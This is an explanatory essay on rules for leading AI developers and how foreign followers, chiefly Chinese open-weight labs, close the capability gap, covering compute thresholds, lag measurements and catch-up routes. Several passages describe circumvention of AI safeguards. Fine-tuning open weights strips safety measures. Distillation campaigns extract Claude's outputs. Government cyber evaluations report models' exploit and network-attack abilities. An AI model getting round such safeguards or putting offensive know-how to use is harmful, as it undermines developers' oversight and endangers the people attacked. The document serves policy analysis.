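# Rules for leading AI developers and the foreign developers who catch up

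## What are rules for leading AI developers, and why might followers defeat them?

Rules for leading AI developers are laws that place duties on the few companies building the most capable AI models. A typical law requires a company to publish a safety plan, test its models for dangerous abilities and report serious incidents to the government. Several jurisdictions now have such rules, but each can bind only the companies within its reach. Companies elsewhere build similar models some months later, and Chinese companies in particular often publish theirs for anyone to download.

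The *leader* is the company whose model is the first to have a given capability, and a *follower* is a company that reaches the same capability later. One firm can lead in programming and follow in mathematics. OpenAI led in September 2024 with o1, a model that reasons through a problem before answering. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes how Google, the Chinese company DeepSeek and nearly every other serious developer then replicated the approach. A *first-instance rule* is a legal duty that falls on whoever first builds a model at the frontier. It applies to leaders, and the dispute is about what happens when followers catch up.

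### Frontier models and compute thresholds

*Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, defines frontier models as the most capable models available at a given time, so a frontier model of 2024 is an ordinary one today. Developers often train frontier models with the largest datasets and the most computing power. Building one costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, and Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American firms do so.

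Some lawmakers have tried to regulate the uses of AI instead of its developers. HB 1709, a bill Texas legislators considered in early 2025, would have required risk plans and impact assessments from developers, distributors and business users whenever an AI system affected someone's access to a job, a loan or insurance. On Ball and Ramakrishnan's reading, an employer who merely advertised a vacancy on social media might have had to write one. A rule on frontier developers would not apply to that employer. Such a rule is also better suited to the dangers its supporters worry about. If training has given a model the ability to help with a biological weapon, or a tendency to deceive its users, the developer can do much more about it than the users can.

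The small number of firms is itself an attraction. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) makes the point that only a few companies can carry out a frontier training run, and only once or twice a year, so the burden on the rest of the industry is low. Ball and Ramakrishnan add a modest purpose that critics of these rules tend to skip. Nobody yet knows how large the risks are or when they will arrive, and they think the main job of such a law, for now, is to let officials and the public find out. (Ball has since gone to work for OpenAI, one of the firms such a law would cover.)

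A law of this kind has to specify which models count, preferably before anyone has built them. It usually does so by setting a threshold of *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP. A developer whose model passes the threshold takes on extra duties. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes the threshold's purpose as pre-selection, meaning that it picks out potentially dangerous models for closer attention, such as capability tests, reports to the regulator and incident monitoring. Crossing it does not prove that a model is dangerous. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls compute a very imperfect proxy for risk but recommends it because regulators can measure it fairly easily.

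The European Union's AI Act sets the threshold at 10^25 operations. Models above it may pose what the Act calls "systemic risk", and their providers must evaluate them. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025, set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26, as did SB 1047, a California bill vetoed in September 2024. Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) says the figures differ because the Europeans wanted to cover models at the frontier at the time as well as any beyond it, while the Americans wanted to cover only those beyond it.

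Luong puts Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, at 5 × 10^26 operations and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, from the same year, at 1.5 × 10^25. Grok 4 passes both the European and American thresholds. Qwen3-Max, with about a thirty-third of the compute, passes the European threshold but reaches only 15% of the American one.

How closely compute tracks capability is disputed. In September 2024, the month SB 1047 was vetoed, OpenAI released o1 and a much smaller model, o1-mini, which beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan judge that the bill would almost certainly have missed o1-mini. Models like these perform better when they use more computing power while answering, which a count of training operations leaves out. Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the rules to companies instead of models, covering, for example, any company that spends more than $1 billion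 a year on AI research and development.

### Hosted models and open weights

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called *weights*, which a computer adjusts during training until the model produces useful text. Anyone who has the weights and enough hardware can run the model, so a developer's choice to release the weights or keep them private determines what it can control afterwards.

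Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model from the American company Anthropic, is a *hosted model*. Customers use it over the internet, but it runs on Anthropic's servers and its weights, or parameters, never leave them. Anthropic can check requests for misuse, decline some of them, close accounts, alter the model or take it offline. Kimi K3, which the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI launched on 17 July 2026, is an *open-weight* model. Moonshot has posted its 2.8 trillion parameters for anyone to download, run and modify.

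Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model card that accompanies the weights, contains evidence of the first kind of control. It compares K3 with its American rivals on 80 programming tasks, some of which concern computer security. Claude Fable 5 refused one task, and on 13 others the service switched to a substitute. OpenAI's safeguard against cyber misuse intervened on ten of the 80 for GPT-5.6 Sol, also a hosted model. The figures, which Moonshot published to explain its rivals' scores, show that the providers controlled users' access to the models, but not whether any of the blocked requests was dangerous.

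For ten days Moonshot was in the same position. It stopped taking new subscriptions three days after launching K3 because demand far exceeded its computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, and nobody without an account could use the model. The company then published the weights on 27 July. It can still close accounts on its own service, but it cannot control or count the copies running elsewhere. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond DeepSeek* that people can run open models on any adequate machine, so no central source has complete information about where they go.

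Moonshot does keep a little leverage, partly through its licence. K3's successor is Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot released in early November 2026. Under its licence, firms that sell access to the model and earn more than $20 million a year need a separate agreement with Moonshot, and very large products must display the model's name (Metro Libre, *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*). But these conditions help only if Moonshot can enforce them. Meta's licence for its open-weight Llama models prohibited military use, and *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that the Chinese military used them anyway.

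The other part is what the developer does before publication. Moonshot says that it removed cybersecurity data from K3.1 Pro's training, and that the released version solves 81% of the problems on one hard security test, compared with 90.5% for an unrestricted version. After publication, the developer can no longer intervene, and anyone with the weights can train the model further on their own data. Özcan and colleagues report that users can remove safeguards this way with little cost or effort, sometimes unintentionally.

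Publishing a model's weights makes it only partly open. Few people own machines that can hold K3's 2.8 trillion parameters, so most users will reach it through a company's servers, and that company can choose to monitor use and refuse requests, as Anthropic does. A model with open weights is also not necessarily open source, since its developer can publish the weights without disclosing the training data.

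### The Chinese developers

Six Chinese companies come up often in this debate. DeepSeek, a Hangzhou start-up that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, startled investors worldwide in January 2025 with its open-weight reasoning model, R1. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, makes the Qwen models, which in September 2025 overtook Llama as the most downloaded family on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Moonshot AI makes Kimi and counts Alibaba and Tencent among its investors. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, came out of Tsinghua University and makes the GLM models; the US government put it on a trade blacklist in January 2025. Tencent, known for games and messaging, and Xiaomi, known for phones, also build models. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that by July 2026 open-weight models from Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, Z.ai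 and another Chinese firm, MiniMax, held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers choose among hundreds of models.

Chinese firms give their models' weights away partly because they are short of computing power. American export controls have limited their access to advanced chips since 2022, and a firm that cannot serve all its customers can let others run its model in their own data centres. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told Scientific American that the controls do not fully explain the strategy but make it more attractive. Firms also lose less revenue by publishing weights than one might expect. Moonshot still sells access to K3 through its own service, and Alibaba hopes that companies which adopt Qwen will rent its cloud. Meinhardt and colleagues think it uncertain whether the strategy will pay in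 the long run.

Researchers at these firms also want the respect of their peers abroad, and once some firms published strong models, the rest came under pressure to do the same. Baidu, whose chief executive had been one of China's most vocal advocates of closed models, did so in June 2025.

The Chinese government's planning documents have favoured open-source development since 2017, and state media present open models as a gift to poorer countries, as in People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026). It is harder to tell how much this official approval explains why Chinese developers release open models. Meinhardt and colleagues found little or no sign of direct state support behind DeepSeek's early success, and Luong treats it as an open question whether China's approach reflects preference or necessity. American companies release open models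 too. Meta did much to popularise the practice in 2023, and OpenAI and Google both publish open-weight models while keeping their best ones on their own servers.

### The objection

The case against first-instance rules runs in four steps:

1. The rule binds the leader.
2. A follower abroad reaches the same capability some months later (three to nine, going by the estimates in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*).
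3. The rule does not bind the follower.
4. So the capability becomes available anyway, without whatever precautions the rule secured.

The history of o1 shows how followers might defeat rules for leading developers. Suppose that in September 2024 a law had required OpenAI to test o1 for dangerous abilities and keep any it found behind safeguards on its servers. DeepSeek, which the law would not have covered, published the weights of R1 on 20 January 2025 under a licence that permits almost any use. R1 relied on the same reasoning approach, and Özcan and colleagues describe DeepSeek's and OpenAI's models of early 2025 as comparable. Anyone who wanted a strong reasoning model without OpenAI's safeguards would have had to wait only four months.

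The fourth step depends largely on open weights. A follower that kept its model hosted could still monitor use and refuse requests, and its own government could order it to. Once the weights are published, nobody can do this for every copy. Özcan and colleagues describe the result among developers generally, where one company can publish, with minimal evaluation, a model that another considers too dangerous to publish.

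American politicians and executives often make a related argument about losing a race. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that if American companies slow down by more than their lead, projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, calls this and similar claims the "but China" bundle. When she asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, no one had a clear answer. In the race argument, the harm comes from delaying the leader, but the four steps don't depend on delay. A rule could put no burden on the leader, leave it well ahead, and still fail to keep a dangerous ability from becoming available.

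Defenders of the rules reply in three ways. First, they argue that the lead time, the months in which a capability exists but is not yet widely available, gives people a valuable chance to prepare. Second, governments can slow the follower or keep it out by restricting its access to chips, hindering *distillation* (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one) or barring its models from domestic servers. Third, governments can reach an agreement that places the follower under similar duties at home.

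## How far behind are the followers?

All three replies depend on how long the lag is. If a follower needs a year to match the leader, defenders can prepare and governments can act, but if it needs six weeks, they can do very little. Estimates published in 2026 range from about two to nine months, and much of the spread comes from differences in what people measured and how.

### Measuring a lag

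A follower's lag is the number of months from the date a leading model first scored as high as the follower's model on some test to the release of the follower's model. The test is usually a *benchmark*, a fixed set of questions or tasks with checkable answers. One benchmark covers one kind of skill, so researchers often combine many of them into an index. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, and its table of scores is enough for a worked example.

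Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, on 20 April 2026. It scored 151.6 on the index, slightly more than the 150.0 OpenAI's GPT-5 scored in August 2025. The next leader, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, scored 153.5 when it came out on 18 November 2025, so K2.6 was five months behind on the day of its release.

The gap can also be measured in index points. The best model available on 20 April was GPT-5.4 Pro, at 157.7, about 6 points above K2.6. The leaders have recently improved by roughly 15 points a year, and at that pace 6 points is just under five months. The two methods agree in this case, but they can differ. When a leader releases a much stronger model, the gap in points widens that day while the lag in months stays the same.

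Press reports often give the gap as a percentage instead. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports an estimate by the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence that Chinese models trailed American ones by 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and from 10–15% over the year before. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3%. These percentages don't show how far behind the Chinese models are in time. On Epoch's index, K2.6 was only 4% below GPT-5.4 Pro but five months behind it, and GPT-4 is only 20% below GPT-5.4 Pro despite being three years older. Qian observes that evaluations over the past year have consistently put China months behind, while commentators have kept describing it as catching up. Shrinking percentages probably contribute to that impression.

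### Epoch's four months

Developers release open models at irregular intervals, so Epoch AI averaged the lag over every day from 1 January to 28 May for its May 2026 estimate, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*. For each day, its researchers took the best open-weight model then available, found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better, and counted the days since. The lag averaged four months. The average gap in points was 8 (90% confidence interval 7 to 11), about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

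The estimated lag depends heavily on what counts as "significantly better". Epoch gives K2.6's score an uncertainty range of 148.4 to 159.3, which is wider than the 8-point gap being measured. Epoch therefore resampled its benchmark results at random many times and recalculated every model's score each time. It counted an open model as level with an older leader if the open model came out ahead in at least 5% of these reruns, so a model could score lower in 95% of them and still count as having caught up. When Epoch required the open model's score to be higher outright, the average lag rose to six months. An 8-point gap, at 15 points a year, also works out to a little over six months. The stricter figure seems closer to what most people would mean by catching up.

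A daily average also includes the wait between releases. K2.6 was five months behind when it came out. With no better open model to replace it, it would have been more than six months behind by 28 May. Studies that compare release dates leave this wait out.

In October 2025, Epoch estimated the gap at three months, or about 7 points. That estimate covered almost three years, starting in January 2023, and the new one covers five months, so the increase from three months to four is weak evidence that the gap is growing.

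### Tests by the British and American governments

A general index is a poor guide to the specific abilities that safety rules cover. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) therefore tested only hacking, and published the results in July 2026 in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The institute gave each model 70 short tasks, the easiest suited to a data analyst with little security knowledge and the hardest to an expert with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

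The institute also tested the models on simulated computer networks. One of these, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack across about 20 machines, which the institute estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and was not a leader in hacking even then. The institute treats these results as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has only a few such networks, and because a model may stall when it loses track of a long task, even if it has the hacking skill.

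From this, UK AISI estimated a lag of 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. A full attempt at the simulated network also cost less with the open models, at an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with either Opus model.

The institute warned against drawing conclusions about any ability other than hacking. A model four months behind at hacking could be level with the leaders in biology, or a year behind. The institute also warned against using the figure to predict future gaps. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had recorded, and the open models it tested had only matched leaders from before those jumps.

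The institute's American counterpart, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), estimated a longer lag for V4-Pro. CAISI (2026) tested the model in hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and found it level with GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

CAISI uses a statistical method from school exams, treating models as students and tasks as questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is 1/(1 + e^(δ − θ)). The chance is one half when ability equals difficulty and approaches certainty as ability rises above difficulty. CAISI estimates all the abilities and difficulties together from the record of successes and failures. On the resulting scale, V4-Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260, so GPT-5.5 should succeed more than nine times in ten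 on a task that V4-Pro solves half the time.

### Why a lag can look too short

In DeepSeek's own published test results, V4-Pro was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. V4-Pro was therefore either two or eight months behind that spring, depending on the estimate.

The individual scores partly explain this. On public question sets, CAISI recorded 97% for V4-Pro and 100% for GPT-5.5 in competition mathematics, and 90% and 96% in graduate-level science. The gap was wider on PortBench, an unpublished programming test that CAISI wrote, where V4-Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. It was also wider on a set of abstract puzzles with restricted access, where V4-Pro scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%.

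One problem is that the public tests have become too easy. When the leaders score close to 100%, they have little room to show how much better they are. The other problem is that developers can train towards a public test, on purpose or because its questions have ended up in the training data. Epoch gives this as one reason its own estimate of the gap may be too short, since open models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong by the developers of the WeirdML benchmark, compares public and private tests and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. That factor is rough, as the developers describe their data as the best they could find with moderate effort.

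CAISI, an American agency, says it committed to its list of benchmarks before it had the results, which would make it harder to choose tests that favor American companies. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on the science questions to check that it was running the model properly. Outsiders can't check PortBench, though, because the test has to stay private to remain useful.

Estimates can also understate the lag, because most count from the leader's public release of a model and leaders hold back their best models. *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (ChinaTalk, December 2026) argues that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their strongest models in-house for months while Chinese developers tend to rush theirs out, and adds two months to the American lead as a personal estimate. CAISI's results on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, show the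 effect. GLM-5.2 scored 21%, GPT-5.5 41%, and Claude Mythos Preview, which was not on general sale, 57%.

Whether to add those months depends on the purpose of the estimate. An estimate of when criminals could first use a capability should start from its public release. If the developer gives defenders early access, an estimate of how long they have to prepare should start from the day the capability existed.

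### Why a lag can look too long

An index averages over fields, and a follower may be much closer to the leader in one field than in others. In November 2025 CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, then the strongest Chinese model. On one set of hacking challenges it scored 40% and GPT-5 scored 74%. On problems from a Stanford mathematics tournament it scored 93% and GPT-5 scored 92%, so that test showed no lag in mathematics.

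GLM-5.2 is the best-documented case. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which was six months older, but similar in hacking ability to Opus 4.6, which was only four months older. A security team that planned around the overall figure would have two months less than it expected. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), by a programmer who publishes as yaroslavvb, estimates a lag of 3.4 months using a general index from the firm Artificial Analysis. The author adds that this is the lag behind the earlier leader that GLM-5.2 had matched, and that Claude Fable 5, the best closed model that week, was further ahead, with 60 points to GLM-5.2's 51.

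| Who measured GLM-5.2 | Ability | Comparable American model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai, its developer | Coding | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | Two months or less |
| yaroslavvb | General index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| UK AISI | Short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| CAISI | Hacking | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI | Overall | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| UK AISI | Simulated network attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |

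The four-month figure for hacking is the most reliable one here, because two institutes reached it using different sets of tasks. The coding figure is the least reliable. GLM-5.2 topped one worldwide ranking for agentic coding, in which a model completes a multi-step programming job on its own. But it scored only 42% on PortBench, while Opus 4.6, which is older than both models Z.ai compared GLM-5.2 with, scored 60%.

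Careless testing can also make the lag look longer than it is. The LessWrong post points out that people who want to keep their test questions private often rent open models from outside hosts, and some hosts run the models badly. CAISI avoided this by running the weights on its own servers. UK AISI thinks its results slightly understate what the open models can do, because it didn't make the special effort that a serious attacker would to get the best out of them.

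### Open against closed, and Chinese against American

Epoch's four-month figure measures how far open models trail closed ones, wherever their developers are based, while CAISI's eight-month figure measures how far a Chinese model trails American ones. DeepSeek published that model's weights, but this doesn't affect CAISI's figure. People often quote the two kinds of figure interchangeably.

Open models and Chinese models are overlapping but different groups. Some open models are American, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and some Chinese models are closed, such as Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus. In the first half of 2026, however, the best open models were Chinese and the best Chinese models were mostly open, so both comparisons measured much the same followers. K2.6, which is Chinese and open, scored 151.6, ahead of Qwen 3.6 Plus at 149.1 and far ahead of gpt-oss-120b at 140.8.

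Estimates of the average lag still differ. ChinaTalk's article cites Epoch's estimate that Chinese models are about seven months behind American ones. For open models, Epoch found a lag of four months, or six under the stricter test. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, used outside data and put open models four to eight months behind.

The right comparison depends on what a law is meant to prevent. The objection to first-instance rules is about foreign models with open weights, so the lag of open models matters more there. If Chinese developers stopped publishing the weights of their best models, the lag of open models would grow immediately, even though the lag of Chinese models would stay the same.

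### Kimi K3 and the months after it

Kimi K3 has been the most closely watched of these models. UK AISI and CAISI tested it together before Moonshot published the weights, and released *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. Their main test, ExploitBench, uses 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and must build the most powerful attack it can. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, in which the attacker can run any program on the target. The American models achieved this on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while K3 never did.

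On The Last Ones, a simulated network attack, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the American leaders reached 28.5. K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while two of the closed models had finished it in six and seven out of ten. The simulated network is easier to attack than a real one because it has no defenders and alarms have no consequences. Even so, the institutes concluded that K3 could attack a small, poorly defended company network by itself once someone had given it a way in. A lag in months would not have shown that K3, though clearly behind, could still sometimes carry out an attack that matters.

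The assessment does not estimate how many months K3 is behind, and its estimate of K3's overall hacking ability rests on ExploitBench alone. The testers had also switched off the outer safeguards on the American models they compared with K3. An ordinary customer of those models would have faced the safeguards, while K3's own did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. The gap was therefore smaller for someone with bad intentions than the scores suggest.

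Most estimates from autumn 2026 put the followers six to seven months behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reported on 16 October that GLM-5.3, the strongest open model at hacking, scored as well as the closed leaders had 6–7 months earlier. In September, Epoch found a lag of about seven months on a visual reasoning test that uses photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture. On 1 December, 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* put Chinese models six and a half months behind across dozens of tests. A Mozilla report gave a lower figure of four months for Chinese open-weight models, according to Tom's Hardware's September article *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

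Epoch's October estimate of the lag in hacking, 6–7 months, is at the top of the range UK AISI gave in July. A growing lag would fit with the leaders' jump in April, which K3 had not matched three months later. But the two organisations used different tests and ways of counting, so the lag may not have grown.

The nine months that Tom's Hardware reported in late November is a projection of what could happen if Chinese developers lose access to chips and to the outputs of American models. The same article reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's index and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. Artificial Analysis had changed its method a few weeks earlier, which pushed Chinese models down somewhat. GLM-5.2, an older model, had scored 51 on the version used in June, so the 18-point gap in November can't be compared with the 9 points that separated GLM-5.2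 from Claude Fable 5.

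## How do followers catch up?

Chinese developers have stayed within months of the leaders with a fraction of the leaders' computing power. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). A developer with less compute can wait for training to get cheaper, copy published ideas, hire people who know the unpublished ones, do its own research, train on answers from the leader's model, or steal the model itself. The leader can block some of these routes by keeping its model to itself, but others would stay open whatever it did.

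### The falling cost of a fixed capability

Training a model to a given standard gets cheaper every year, because newer chips do more computing per dollar and better algorithms need fewer operations to reach the same result. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) gives an extreme example: training a program to classify photographs with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. OpenAI's GPT-3 language model cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

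As costs fall, more developers can afford a given level of performance, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. Every developer also gets better performance for the same money, which they call the performance effect. They imagine a large investor, a mid-sized company and a small research group, each with a constant budget. The large investor is the first to build a model with a new ability, Capability X. As efficiency improves, the company reaches X too, and eventually so does the small group. By then the same improvements have taken the large investor well beyond X, so it can stay ahead indefinitely even as each ability spreads.

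The access effect matters more for safety rules. For example, the leader's continuing advantage does not stop other developers' models from becoming able to help someone build a biological weapon, though the leader's stronger models may help with defence.

The model makes followers look better placed than they are by holding budgets constant and giving everyone the same efficiency gains. In practice, as Pilz and colleagues acknowledge, large investors have raised their spending faster than others and may keep some advances secret. However, the gap can close completely if performance on a task has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits, for example, passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, which leaves a leader little room to improve.

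Suppose a leader trains a model with 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's executive order, and a follower can use only 10^25, the European threshold. If the compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of r each year, the follower can match the leader's model after 12 × ln(10) / ln(r) months. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts r at about 3, which gives a wait of 25 months. The follower's model would then be as capable as the leader's but still fall below the American threshold. Hardware also gets about 1.3 times cheaper each year, so the cost in dollars falls tenfold in about 20 months.

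The factor of 3 comes from a study of 231 language models built between 2012 and 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) puts the study's result more exactly at a halving of the compute required every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). A tenfold fall takes 3.3 halvings, so the wait is 28 months, with a range of 15 to 48 months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates a much faster fall, with a median of about 10× a year, which would shorten the wait to 12 months. Its individual estimates range from 2× a year, a wait of 40 months, to 400× a year, a wait of less than five months, and the researchers call the method quite unreliable.

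One reason for the disagreement is that progress comes in jumps. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from older networks called LSTMs to the transformer, the design nearly all current language models use. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Small models gained much less. At the smallest scale tested, all the innovations together cut the computation needed by a factor of about 8, compared with an estimated factor of 22,000 over a decade for the field as a whole. A yearly average is therefore a poor guide to any particular year, and a follower with a small budget may gain less than a leader.

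The drop in compute needed to reach a fixed capability probably can't explain the short lags on its own. The central estimate is a drop by a factor of about 1.6 in six months, far short of a factor of ten.

### Published research, open models and staff

DeepSeek's R1 shows how much faster a follower can move when it knows what to copy. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about 4 × 10^24 operations to train R1, against 4 × 10^25 for OpenAI's o1, though it calls the o1 figure a speculative guess. Waiting for the required computation to fall tenfold would have taken two years or more. DeepSeek took four months because o1's release had already shown that reasoning models worked.

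A similar thing happened with AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Knowing little more than the general outline of DeepMind's design, a small academic team built a rival, RoseTTAFold, within seven months. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, and AlphaFold 2 scored about 90%. Epoch roughly estimates that the academics used half as much compute as DeepMind.

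Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of the leader's launch would need perhaps three more months for a training run, while the leader kept improving. MiniMax and Z.ai also use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which suggests that they can't just copy the leaders' methods. For these reasons, Epoch AI doubts that borrowed ideas can make up for a tenfold difference in compute.

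A follower can start from an open model's weights and skip the most expensive stage of training. American companies do this too. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a version of Moonshot's Kimi, according to a November 2026 report in the Hindustan Times. A leader can control access only to its own weights. Since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their best weights private, the strongest open weights now come mostly from other followers.

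Knowledge also spreads when researchers move. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and interned at Google Brain and Meta, according to a commentary from the Washington think tank CEPA. But American training isn't essential, since DeepSeek's founder earned both his degrees in China and reportedly made a point of hiring home-grown researchers. The movement of researchers also favours the leaders, because the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic pay their junior researchers about twice what DeepSeek does, after adjusting for prices. This evidence doesn't show how much knowledge any departing employee took with them. Leaders can influence how much knowledge spreads this way through pay and secrecy, but whether they release a model makes little difference to it.

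### The follower's own research and chips

A follower can draw level with the leader by copying, but it needs original work to overtake. DeepSeek has done some, including a design that reduces the memory a model needs and a cheaper method of training by trial and error. Developers short of compute have good reason to try risky ideas like these. Z.ai claims that a new design lets its GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, match models three or four times its size.

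Epoch AI expects the leaders to keep their advantage in research because testing a new algorithm takes a lot of compute. Experiments account for most of AI companies' spending on compute. Transformers came from Google and reasoning models from OpenAI, and both companies had plenty of compute.

Followers also need chips for training. Moonshot rents computing power and prefers overseas providers, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report carried by The Business Times on 26 November 2026. A person familiar with the company said that losing this supply entirely could stretch the time between its major releases from six months to a year or more. Huawei's chips are the main domestic alternative. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, said in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese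 SI models* (2026) that 2027 would be critical in deciding whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance. The American government can affect followers' access to chips, but a leading developer can't do so through decisions about its own model.

### What distillation transfers

In distillation, a weaker model, called the student, trains on the answers of a stronger one, called the teacher. The student can quickly learn what the teacher learned through long, expensive training. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller versions that cost less to run.

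DeepSeek distilled R1, which uses about 37 billion parameters at a time, into several of Alibaba's Qwen models. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for American school students. The distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, the one with 7 billion scored 55.5%, and the smallest, with 1.5 billion, scored 28.9%. The distillation used about 4 billion tokens (the fragments of words that language models process) of training data, which is very little by industry standards.

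A student model learns best what its training questions cover. OpenAI's small models, for example, often do worse than the full-sized ones on tasks that need a lot of factual knowledge. Benchmark scores can also overstate a student's ability, since its developer may have chosen training questions that resemble the tests. And distillation alone probably doesn't produce a strong reasoning model, which also needs large-scale practice by trial and error. Given these limits, Epoch AI guesses that distillation can reduce the compute a follower needs severalfold, but probably not tenfold.

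A teacher model's written reasoning is more useful to a student model than its final answer, because it shows the intermediate steps. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* explains that the company therefore concentrates on protecting this reasoning. The leader's safeguards do not transfer to the student along with the skills. OpenAI also warns that a student trained on harmless programming work may pick up skills that are useful for hacking, so refusing dangerous requests doesn't fully solve the problem.

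### The accusations of 2026

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to improve their own. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accepts that distillation is a legitimate technique but says these firms broke the company's terms of service and its restrictions on where people may use Claude. In September Anthropic reported nearly 200 million suspect exchanges and named Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai among those responsible. OpenAI has made a similar accusation against people associated with Moonshot.

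In April Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused China of taking American laboratories' intellectual property on an "industrial scale". On 23 July the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions and trade blacklisting for distillation that amounts to theft. As of November, officials had not punished any Chinese AI company, according to the Hindustan Times.

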